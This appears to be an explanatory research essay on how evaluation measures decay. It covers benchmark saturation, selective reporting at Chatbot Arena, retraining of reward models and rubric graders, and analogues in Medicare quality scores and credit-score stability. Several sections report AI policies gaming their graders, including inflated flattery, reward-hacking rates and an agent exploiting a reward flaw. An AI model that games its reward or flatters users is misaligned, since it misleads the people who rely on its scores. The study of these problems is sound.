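The result depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is then 0.81, which counts as high saturation. With the full 10,000 questions, the index is practically zero. They report that using the full count leaves the order of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18% of them stay in the same category. The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore less reliable than the ranking of the benchmarks.

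They also found that larger tests were less saturated, though this follows partly from the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell whether it helps.

### Choosing the highest score

Developers use graders for selection as well as training. They save versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best score. They also keep high-scoring answers as training examples for the next model. Removing low scorers narrows the range of scores that remain. If scores follow a bell curve and a developer keeps the top tenth, the standard deviation of the kept scores is about 41% of the original.

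Selection also favours candidates whose errors happen to be in their favour. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good checkpoints, and each score has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard error of 10 points. The winner will score about 20 points too high on average, or two standard errors. If the checkpoints do differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real:

| Standard deviation of true quality | Winner's average lead over the group mean | Real part | Luck |
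|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 22 | 4 | 18 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

As training makes the candidates more alike, the winner's measured lead shrinks much less than its real advantage does. Selection is therefore least trustworthy when the candidates are most alike, even though the winning score still looks impressive. Gandhi and colleagues averaged the results of the last three checkpoints instead of choosing the checkpoint with the best test results. They did this to keep the test results from indirectly guiding training, but averaging also avoids the bias that comes from picking the highest score.

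As in reinforcement learning, a consistent bias does more damage than random error. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers flatter the user, the flattering answers are no better than the rest, and the grader overrates them by one standard deviation. If the developer keeps the top-scoring tenth, about 55% of the kept answers will be flattering. A policy trained to imitate them will probably flatter more often, even without reinforcement learning.

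The comparison with Meyer's selection fails because a developer's candidates are more alike. A health service can open only so many clinics, and they usually differ a good deal in quality, whereas a developer can produce hundreds of nearly identical checkpoints, or thousands of answers, at low cost. The grader's errors then have more influence on which candidates are selected, and the rejected ones seldom leave a public record.

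### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Withholding results hides that record from outsiders. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models. Chatbot Arena is not strictly an automated grader, because people do the judging, but its scores come from a model fitted to their preferences, and developers use those scores to choose between models.

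*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers found that some companies tested several versions privately and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

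To show that luck alone could help, the team entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from choosing the best of many versions, but reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

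LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. By its own estimate, a developer gains only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two estimates seem to measure different things. The simulated gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies that the versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, which could include real differences in quality, while LMArena's 11 points from 50 versions implies about 5 points, close to what voting error alone would produce. If users really prefer the version a developer selects, its higher score is partly deserved.

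LMArena also points out, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. This doesn't answer the criticism, because selecting the highest score turns such random variation into an inflated result. The intervals extended roughly 21 points either way. If they were 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score more than 20 points too high.

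A better defence is that voting continues after release. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes on the released model would cut the excess to about 5 or 6 points. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes correct for luck, but they don't help when a version scores well because it suits voters' tastes in ways that don't reflect quality.

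They also don't recover the unpublished results. LMArena first responded publicly that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, replied that this doesn't address the main objection, which is that companies can still enter dozens of models, publish the best score and leave the others hidden. In response to the charge of favouritism, LMArena says that any developer may test privately, as far as capacity allows, and that its testing policy has been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear about this.

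Private testing also lets developers collect the prompts that users send to their models, which they can then use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When the team increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the live leaderboard, but it does show that Arena data can help developers train a model for a particular test.

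Meyer's clinics still treat patients when they withhold their scores, but the public never uses a chatbot version that its developer abandons. The harm is that readers don't know how many versions the developer tested to get the published score, so they can't allow for luck. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. The best of three equally good versions would still score too high, but by about 0.85 standard errors instead of two.

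## Does retraining the grader on new outputs restore its validity?

New votes at Chatbot Arena correct a score inflated by luck. Developers can also use new judgements to repair the grader itself, by collecting preferences on a policy's answers as training changes them and retraining the reward model. Experiments suggest that this makes the grader considerably better, but only as good as the people or models that supply the new labels.

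### The retraining cycle

In each round, developers sample answers from the current policy, have people or a trusted model label which answers are better, fit a new reward model to the labels, and train the policy against it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early use of this cycle, in which the team updated its reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback.

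*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains why one round of reward model training may not be enough. Few of the initial policy's answers deserve a high reward, so the first reward model is trained on few answers as good as those a better policy writes.

A new round would help in the earlier example of padded answers, where a reward model fitted to answers of 50 to 300 words kept rewarding length beyond 300 words, even though quality fell. Suppose training has pushed the policy's answers to between 500 and 700 words, and labellers comparing them prefer the shorter ones. A reward model fitted to both the old and new labels can learn that the best length is between 300 and 500 words.

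A reward model fitted only to the new labels would learn that shorter is always better. If the developers then restarted the policy from its original answers, training would push its answers towards 50 words. The next labels would favour longer answers again, and answer length could swing back and forth as the scholarship weights did.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues ran the cycle for four rounds and compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold standard and supplied all the labels. In each round, it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating human feedback. They tested the policy on 2,000 held-out instructions every 300 steps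 of its training. They ran most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

Retraining the reward model helped a great deal. In the first round, the gold-standard score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances. This was true whether the reward model was trained on the labels from all four rounds, only the latest labels, or a sample of 1,000 labels from all rounds. Using all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but fitting the reward model then takes more computation every round.

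Some of this improvement may come from having more labels rather than fresher ones. With pooling, the reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, and Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. But the runs that used only the latest labels never had more than 1,000 comparisons at a time and still improved substantially on the first round, so freshness itself must help. Wolf and colleagues did not try 4,000 labels on the original policy's answers, which would have shown how much of pooling's advantage came from quantity alone.

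The gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after four in every design. More rounds might not remove it. Wolf and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantee for repeated retraining does not cover this cycle, because a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy.

The team also tried using the reward models from earlier rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores of all past models, or averaging their parameters into one model, did no better overall than the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched the results of pooled labels by the fourth round.

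### Can a better grader rescue an overoptimised policy?

At the start of each round, developers must also decide which policy to train. Restarting from the original policy was the safest choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, and they note that Bai and colleagues did the same. When Wolf and colleagues carried the latest policy forward instead, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold-standard score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

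Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. After long training, a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy produces. Suppose 99.99% of a policy's answers open with an empty compliment. In a batch of 256 answers, there is a 97% chance that all of them will include it. The new reward model may score answers without the compliment higher, but the policy will rarely produce one.

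A compromise is to start each round partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy. This improved the average result in every round, and more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Retraining therefore repaired the grader much more readily than the policy, so a developer who wants the benefit of a new grader may have to discard the policy training done with the old one.

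### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Studies of overoptimisation usually compare the reward model's average score with the gold standard's. Wolf and colleagues argue that averages miss disagreements about the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most, so they compared the full distributions of scores using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

They first rescale each set of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which policies it favours. They then calculate:

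MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

The similarity of two scores is 1 if they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose the gold standard scores half of the answers −1 and the other half +1, while the reward model scores 80% of them −0.5 and 20% of them +2. Both sets of scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If similarity is exp(−difference²/2), then MMD² is 0.568 + 0.694 − 2 × 0.545, or about 0.17, whereas identical distributions would give 0.

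In the experiment, the gap between the average scores narrowed from round to round, but it did not capture all of the remaining disagreement. Within every round, the MMD rose again once the policy had moved far from its starting point, and it rose fastest in the first round.

The MMD can also miss errors, because it does not take into account which answer received which score. If the gold standard gives three answers 1, 2 and 3, and the reward model gives them 3, 1 and 2, the distributions are identical and the MMD is 0, although the correlation between the scores is −0.5. This is the decoupling problem from the five clinics. A low MMD therefore does not show that a reward model's scores are valid, although a high one is good evidence that something is wrong with the model.

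### Updating feedback during a single training run

Wolf and colleagues changed the reward model only between full training runs. More recent systems change the grader or its feedback every few steps, on the grounds that a policy's mistakes change as it learns. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in four kinds of task. They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, and plotted the descriptions so that similar ones lay close together. The main clusters moved clearly during training in online shopping and web search, but overlapped more in household and science tasks. Two-dimensional plots can exaggerate how separate groups are, so this evidence is only suggestive.

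Their system, ECHO, trains a critic that writes advice. The policy attempts a task, the critic writes eight diagnoses of what went wrong, and the policy tries again with each of them. The critic earns a reward according to how much the score improves:

Critic's reward = log((1.1 − old score) / (1.1 − new score))

Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.05. This encourages the critic to find the small faults that remain in good attempts. The table gives the final scores of a 4-billion-parameter policy.

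| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Web search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

In two of the four tasks, a frozen critic was worse than having no critic. However, the frozen critic appears never to have been trained to give advice, so the table mixes the effect of staleness with the effect of being untrained. The shopping task offers better evidence of staleness, because there the frozen critic kept up early in training and fell behind later. The scores in ECHO come from a separate reward model that stays the same throughout, not from the critic.

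*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the scoring itself, in creative writing and role-play. Its grader combines several components, each with its own criteria and way of turning a judgement into a number. Every five training steps, an AI system examines recent answers and their scores, looks for a fault in the grader, and proposes several repairs. EvoRS tests the old grader and the repaired versions on the same recent answers and adopts a repair only if it fixes the fault without spoiling scores that were already useful.

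| Grader | Writing quality | Writing: gaming rate | Role-play quality | Role-play: gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

The gaming rate is how often answers showed patterns that the researchers had listed in advance as reward hacking. Training with either fixed grader roughly doubled this rate in writing, while training with EvoRS slightly reduced it. EvoRS beat the better fixed grader on writing quality by only half a point, but in role-play the fixed graders made the policy worse and EvoRS made it clearly better. The quality scores are averages from three language models, so any bias those models share with the grader would inflate the scores.

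Another experiment used the final EvoRS grader, unchanged, from the start of training. Quality fell to 56.3 in writing and 60.6 in role-play, little better than with the simple fixed rubric. The benefit therefore came mostly from changing the grader as the policy changed. One possible reason is that the final rules target the faults of a late policy and are less useful for telling an early policy's answers apart.

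A grader can spread its scores more widely than another and still be gamed more often. In the same experiments, a rival method that adds new criteria based on the policy's current answers produced more than twice as much score variance as EvoRS among role-play answers to the same prompt. But its gaming rate was 9.6%, the highest of all the methods in role-play.

### Where do the new labels come from?

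In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the same model supplied the labels and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that retraining brings a grader closer to its labeller's judgement, but it cannot show whether that judgement is right. This limitation matters more than the small size of their models, because human labellers make systematic mistakes.

Suppose a policy gives 100 wrong answers, 50 obviously wrong and 50 subtly wrong. Labellers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Each round of retraining removes every error they caught and adds no new ones.

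| Round | Wrong answers | Errors that labellers catch | Subtle errors as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 50% |
| 2 | 45 | 13 | 89% |
| 3 | 33 | 7 | 98% |
| 4 | 26 | 5 | over 99% |

By the fourth round, labellers report 91% fewer errors, but the true number has fallen by only 74%, and almost all the remaining errors are ones that labellers usually miss. This example is optimistic because labellers may also prefer a confident falsehood to a hedged truth. Retraining would then give the new reward model more evidence in favour of the falsehood, and the policy would produce more of it.

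Human labels are also slow and expensive to collect, as *RLHF Deciphered* notes, so many recent systems generate their own. RACE, the system in which Chen and colleagues retrain a rubric writer when scores bunch together, depends heavily on its earlier scores. It saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from a group that the old rubric could barely separate. It then rewards new rubrics for widening the gap between the two answers in the same direction:

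Reward = new gap / old gap, limited to between −1 and 1

If the old rubric's scores for two answers differ by less than 0.05, the formula treats the difference as 0.05. Suppose the old rubric gave 0.82 to a padded answer and 0.80 to a better, concise one. A new rubric that scores them 0.90 and 0.60 earns the full reward of 1, while one that correctly scores the concise answer 0.30 higher earns −1. If the old scores were equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule decides which answer counts as better, and the rubric writer learns an arbitrary preference.

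Despite this, RACE's rubrics improved by outside standards. They scored 49.2 on RewardBench 2 and 35.0 on JudgeBench, two public tests of grading, while rubrics from a system that retrains on a fixed schedule scored 46.0 and 32.2. A policy trained with RACE averaged 73.0 on eight tests with known answers, compared with 70.1 for one trained on fixed rubrics written by the same base model. The old orderings must have been right often enough to be useful, but this does not mean RACE corrected the cases where they were wrong. The judge that applies the rubrics stayed frozen throughout, so there is no reason to expect that its own biases disappeared.

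Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, try to avoid this circularity, warning that a judge that labels its own training data may reinforce its biases. In their system, a Challenger model writes difficult tasks, a Solver model answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Judge's training labels come from how the system produced each answer:

- The Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has been training to answer.
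- An answer that the system assembles from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than the Solver's direct answer.

Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. It rated the Solver's answer above the Challenger's in 87.9% of pairs in the first round and in about 66% in later rounds, as the tasks became harder for both. It rated the assembled answer above the direct one in 21.1% of pairs in the first round, but this figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. By this standard, most of the subtask-based labels were wrong in the first three rounds. If the two comparisons supplied equal numbers of labels, about 55% of first-round labels were right.

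This may explain why a frozen Judge did almost as well as a retrained one for the first three rounds. After that, the policy trained with the frozen Judge stopped improving. It finished at 52.7 on tests with checkable answers, compared with 54.4 for the policy trained with the retrained Judge. On open-ended tests, which other language models grade, it scored 16.4, compared with 20.8. Chu and colleagues used the test results to decide when to stop training each system, which probably inflated all these scores slightly.

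Robots provide more trustworthy labels because a robot either completes its task or fails. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to estimate, at each moment of an attempt, the probability that the robot will succeed. The model learns its final estimate from the actual outcome and each earlier estimate from one made a moment later, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back to the start of the attempt.

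A reward model that estimates the chance of success partway through an attempt goes out of date as the policy changes, even if it was perfectly accurate at first. Suppose the first policy drops a bowl in 60% of the attempts in which it lifts one, so an attempt has a 40% chance of success once the bowl is lifted. If a later policy drops it only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 90%, but a fixed reward model will still estimate 40%.

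Wu and colleagues' method, RLER, alternates between updating the reward model on new attempts and training the policy. On real robots, its success rates were 8 to 12 percentage points higher than those with a fixed reward model, and 15 to 20 points higher in conditions unlike those of the original training. The comparison is more convincing than most because the fixed version had the same accumulated data and the same budget for policy training, so the advantage cannot come simply from having more data.

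Physical outcomes can still mislead a grader if they are recorded poorly. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, warns that an automatic check of a robot's grasp can miss whatever its sensors don't detect, and that training can then reinforce the error. For example, a check that only confirms that the gripper is holding something would count a grasp as successful even if it crushed an egg.

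### Reasons to keep a grader fixed

A fixed grader makes scores comparable over time. If a policy's average reward is 5 in March and 8 in April, but the developers replaced the reward model in between, the increase may not reflect any improvement in the policy, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. They could still compare the two months by scoring the saved March answers with the new model. EvoRS likewise tests old and new graders on identical answers, and it keeps the grader fixed between changes so that rewards stay consistent.

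Holding the grader fixed also gives the policy a stable signal to learn from. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025) train chemistry models this way in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*. One copy of a model turns a molecule into, for example, a written description, and a second copy scores the description by how probable it makes the original molecule. They hold the second copy fixed within each round, partly to save computation and partly to stabilise the reward, and then swap the two roles. If both copies changed at once, a higher reward could mean either a better description or a more lenient scorer.

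Most systems that retrain a grader therefore also freeze it for a while, and they differ mainly in how long they freeze it. The amount of work in a training step varies between systems.

| System | What changes | Time between changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Reward model | About a week |
| Wolf and colleagues | Reward model | 6,000 policy steps |
| RACE | Rubric writer | 21 to 27 policy steps on average |
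| J-Zero | Judge | 15 Solver steps |
| EvoRS | Criteria and scoring rules | 5 policy steps or more |
| ECHO | Critic | Every step |

There is little evidence on the best interval between retrainings. When Chen and colleagues retrained RACE's rubric writer on a fixed schedule instead of when scores bunched together, the policy's average was 71.3 rather than 73.0, and the rubrics scored 44.3 rather than 49.2 on RewardBench 2. This suggests that, at least in that system, developers should retrain when the grader shows signs of trouble rather than on a fixed schedule.

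The case for freezing a grader is strongest when the new labels are corrupt, though freezing also preserves any errors the grader has already learned. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) studies agents whose observed reward includes a bonus for exploiting a flaw. A reward model that kept training on those rewards would learn to reward the exploit, so the researchers froze one after an initial period of training. The frozen model worked where its early data captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor test environment, the early data did not, and the agent still learned to exploit the flaw.

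## Can the scores themselves show that a measure has decayed?

Chen and colleagues retrained their rubric writer whenever its scores bunched together. They needed only the scores to detect this. Health agencies, banks and test makers have used similar checks for years, because they already have the scores and a second measure costs money.

### Medicare's test for topped-out measures

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people and some younger disabled people. It also collects quality scores from hospitals and clinics. Its rules call a measure "topped out" when performance is "so high and unvarying" that the measure no longer supports meaningful distinctions. The eCFR's *Requirements under the Hospital Outpatient Quality Reporting (OQR) Program*, the government's online text of the regulation, gives the test in force in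 June 2026. A measure must meet both conditions:

- The 75th and 90th percentiles of hospitals' scores are within two standard errors of each other.
- The truncated coefficient of variation is at most 0.10.

A quarter of hospitals score above the 75th percentile and a tenth above the 90th. CMS calculates the truncated coefficient of variation by dropping the lowest and highest 5% of scores, then dividing the standard deviation of the rest by their mean. A measure that meets both conditions becomes a candidate for removal.

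CMS has applied the same two conditions to dialysis clinics, whose payments depend partly on their scores. The January 2025 text of the dialysis regulation on FindLaw contains no topped-out test. Under that text, a clinic earns 10 points on a measure if it reaches the 90th percentile of an earlier period, and no achievement points if it falls below the 15th. The points are spread over the range between those percentiles even when it is narrow, much as GRPO turns near-ties into a full training signal.

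CMS's *Topped-out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2021 ESRD QIP* (2017) covers 14 dialysis measures, including the percentage of patients whose dose of dialysis exceeded a set minimum. Among 6,101 clinics, the 75th percentile for that measure was 96.0%, the 90th was 97.7%, and the standard error was 0.084 points. The truncated scores had a mean of 92.55 and a standard deviation of 3.88, so the coefficient of variation was 0.04, well under the limit. But the measure was not topped out, because the 1.7-point gap between the two percentiles was larger than two standard errors (0.17 points).

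The large number of clinics is the only reason the measure did not count as topped out. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. With the same spread among 59 clinics, the standard error would be 0.85 points, and the measure would count as topped out.

The verdict would also stay the same if the clinics became far more alike. The analysis appears to use the standard error of the average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of clinics. If every clinic moved nine-tenths of the way towards the average, the gap between the percentiles would shrink to 0.17 points and the standard error to 0.0084, so the gap would still be 20 standard errors wide. When scores follow a bell curve, the two percentiles are always about 0.6 standard deviations apart, so the gap is within two standard errors only with ten or fewer clinics.

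With thousands of clinics, the first condition can detect scores clustered at the top of the scale, for example when more than a quarter of clinics score 100% and both percentiles are 100, but it can't detect running down in Meyer's general sense.

A patient also can't use the distribution to tell whether one clinic is better than another, because its percentiles are known precisely but the scores of individual clinics are not. If two clinics with 80 patients each score 96.0% and 97.7%, the 1.7-point difference has a standard error of about 2.8 points from chance alone.

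*Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings Based on Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined this second problem for 28 Medicare hospital measures. On the median measure, 96.0% of hospitals counted as average performers. Even with a median reliability of 0.78, a median of 70.0% of hospitals changed tenth when the study ranked them in tenths, and 43.4% changed quarter when it used quarters. Reliability also requires no second measure, and it is a much better guide to discriminating power than the gap between two percentiles.

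### Recomputing the coefficients

Six of the 14 coefficients in the 2017 analysis are wrong. CMS lists each as below 0.01, but dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives different results.

| Measure | Truncated mean | Truncated standard deviation | Listed coefficient | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without a catheter (%) | 88.73 | 4.78 | <0.01 | 0.05 |
| Patients without high calcium (%) | 97.82 | 1.49 | <0.01 | 0.02 |
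| Infection ratio | 0.964 | 0.57 | <0.01 | 0.59 |
| Readmission ratio | 0.969 | 0.21 | <0.01 | 0.22 |
| Transfusion ratio | 0.948 | 0.46 | <0.01 | 0.49 |
| Hospitalization ratio | 0.978 | 0.20 | <0.01 | 0.20 |

An extra division by 100 would explain all six. The four ratios fail the second condition, although CMS marks them as meeting it. The mistake didn't change any verdict, because no measure met the first condition.

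The first two rows have another weakness, which is that their coefficients depend on the direction of scoring. CMS reversed these measures so that higher is better, by subtracting the mean from 100%. If it had left the catheter measure as the percentage of patients who have a catheter, the mean would be 11.27 and the coefficient would be 0.42, well above the 0.10 limit instead of below it, even though the clinics and the differences between them would be the same.

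CMS's *Topped-Out Analysis of Clinical Measures Proposed for the PY 2020 ESRD QIP* (2016) gives percentiles of 96.0% and 98.0% for dialysis dose, and a truncated standard deviation of 4.20. Both this analysis and the 2017 one use data from 2015, so the differences between their figures must come from how CMS defined the measure or selected the data. They are not evidence that clinics were converging. CMS (2024) has since announced that it is replacing the single dose measure with a group of measures on the same topic.

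### The population stability index

A lender has a different worry about its credit scores. The model behind them may be unreliable for applicants who differ from past borrowers, and the lender has to wait a year or two to see who defaults. The population stability index gives an earlier warning. It compares the distribution of scores now with the distribution when the lender built the model:

Index = sum over all score bands of (share now − original share) × log(share now / original share)

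The logarithm is natural. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the index and its usual thresholds to Lewis in 1994. Below 0.10, the lender does nothing. Between 0.10 and 0.25 it investigates, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model. Here is a small example:

| Score band | Original share | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
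| Second | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| Third | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.127 |

An index of 0.127 is high enough to warrant an investigation. Applicants' scores rose in this example, but the index would also be 0.127 if they had fallen in the same way, with 30% now in the lowest band and 10% in the highest.

The thresholds don't depend on sample size. Even if the population hasn't changed, chance produces an average index of roughly (number of bands − 1) / number of applicants. With ten bands and 50 applicants, that is 0.18, which is past the first threshold. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues with no change in the population, the index for such a sample exceeded 0.25 about 24% of the time. This is a practical problem because, as they point out, some South African banks have portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers.

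They also criticise the index for missing real changes in large samples. With a true index of 0.10 and 500 applicants in ten bands, the measured index exceeded 0.25 only 0.03% of the time. This objection is weaker, because 0.10 is below 0.25 and the rule worked as written. The problem is that nobody derived 0.25 from the amount of change that would harm a model.

An ordinary significance test wouldn't solve this. With ten bands and 10,000 applicants, an index of 0.002 is statistically significant, but no lender would rebuild a model over so small a change. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the lender first decide how far any band's share may move, then test whether the population has moved further. For each band, their statistic divides the squared change in share by the original share, and it then adds up the results. Suppose the lender in the table tolerates changes of up to 5 percentage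 points. Such changes can produce a statistic of at most 0.042, to which the lender adds an allowance for chance that shrinks as the sample grows. The changes in the table give 0.117, so a lender with a large sample would have reason to act.

In *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk*, Burakov and Sudjianto (2026) instead put error bars on the index. They tracked the number of credit inquiries about each applicant in weekly data from the lender Home Credit. The index jumped in April 2020, when lockdown cut applications to as few as 82 in a week, but the error bars also became very wide, so they treat the jump as noise. From May the index stayed moderately high with narrower error bars, and they treat this later rise as real.

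That reading is plausible, but their general advice, to act when the 95% interval excludes zero, would cause many false alarms. The index can't be negative, so chance always pushes it above zero. With 1,000 applicants in ten equal bands and no change in the population, the index will average about 0.009. Their formula gives a standard error of about 0.003, so a typical interval runs from 0.003 to 0.015, and the interval would exclude zero about nine times in ten. It is safer to compare the index with the values chance alone would produce, which in this example exceed 0.017 only 5% of the time.

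### What US supervisors expect of banks

Potgieter and colleagues note that many bank supervisors require the current population to resemble the one used to build a bank's capital models, which help determine how large a financial cushion the bank must hold. The US guidance they cite dates from 2011, and the federal banking agencies replaced it in April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes two ways a bank can check a model. In ongoing monitoring, it evaluates whether the model still performs as expected when the bank's products, clients or markets change. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. If the results keep falling outside limits the bank has set, it may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

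The guidance names no stability index and sets no thresholds. It isn't enforceable, so supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It is mainly meant for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers fitted credit scores but not simple arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative and agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language model to grade its staff's letters to customers has to work out its own controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the agency that supervises national banks, also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and announces a planned request for information on how banks use AI.

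Outcomes analysis is the stronger of the two practices, as the subprime mortgages show. Rajan and colleagues' model rated the 2006 loans safer than the 2001 loans, although far more of the 2006 loans defaulted. A stability index on those predictions might well have raised an alarm, but anyone who investigated would have found borrowers who seemed safer than before. In the hypothetical pool of applicants with identical documents, the index would have stayed at exactly zero when the lender stopped interviewing people, even though defaults rose. But outcomes analysis is slow. The mortgage model predicted default within 24 months, so a lender would have kept making bad loans for up to two years before it had the full results.

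### Test questions that become easier than the rest

An exam score combines answers to separate questions, and test makers can check each question for drift. They repeat some questions from one year to the next to compare the two years' pupils. If pupils have become better at the subject, all the repeated questions should become easier together. A question that becomes much easier than the others may have leaked, or teachers may have started coaching pupils for it. Test makers call this kind of change in a question's difficulty item parameter drift.

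To separate a change in the question from a change in the pupils, they use a statistical model of how people answer. The simplest common one is the Rasch model:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

The Rasch model is the Bradley-Terry formula with a pupil and a question in place of two answers. In this model, a given rise in a pupil's ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by the same factor on every question. The percentages in the next example come from pupils of similar ability within each year.

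| Question | Correct, first year | Correct, second year | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| B | 50% | 60% | 1.5 |
| C | 60% | 69% | 1.5 |
| D | 70% | 78% | 1.5 |
| E | 50% | 80% | 4.0 |

The percentages for A to D rise by different amounts, from 8 to 10 points, but their odds all rise by half, as they would if the second group were simply better. The odds for E rise by far more. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference with 1,000 pupils a year, but with 50 it would be only about two standard errors, and a test maker who checks dozens of questions will find a few differences of that size by luck.

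The test maker can then leave E out when it compares the two years. But it has to find out separately why E became easier, because a new textbook that teaches the topic well would produce the same figures as a leak. If the textbook was the cause, dropping E would hide a real improvement.

This method also depends on most questions remaining valid. If teachers coached pupils equally for all five questions, the odds of a correct answer would rise together, and the gain would look like an improvement in mathematics. If A to D leaked and E did not, E would stand out because it had become harder relative to the others, and the test maker might discard it even though it was the only valid question left.

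### What the distribution of scores can't show

Real improvement and gaming can produce identical scores, as in the earlier health service example. When they do, no statistic calculated from the scores alone can tell them apart.

Some decay can make a measure look healthier, because gaming that widens the spread of scores, as in Frankel and Kartik's model, moves the measure further from the topped-out limits. Decoupling can leave the distribution unchanged, so the stability index for the five hypothetical clinics would have been zero. A manager who followed each clinic from year to year would notice that their order had changed, but would not know which year's order was right.

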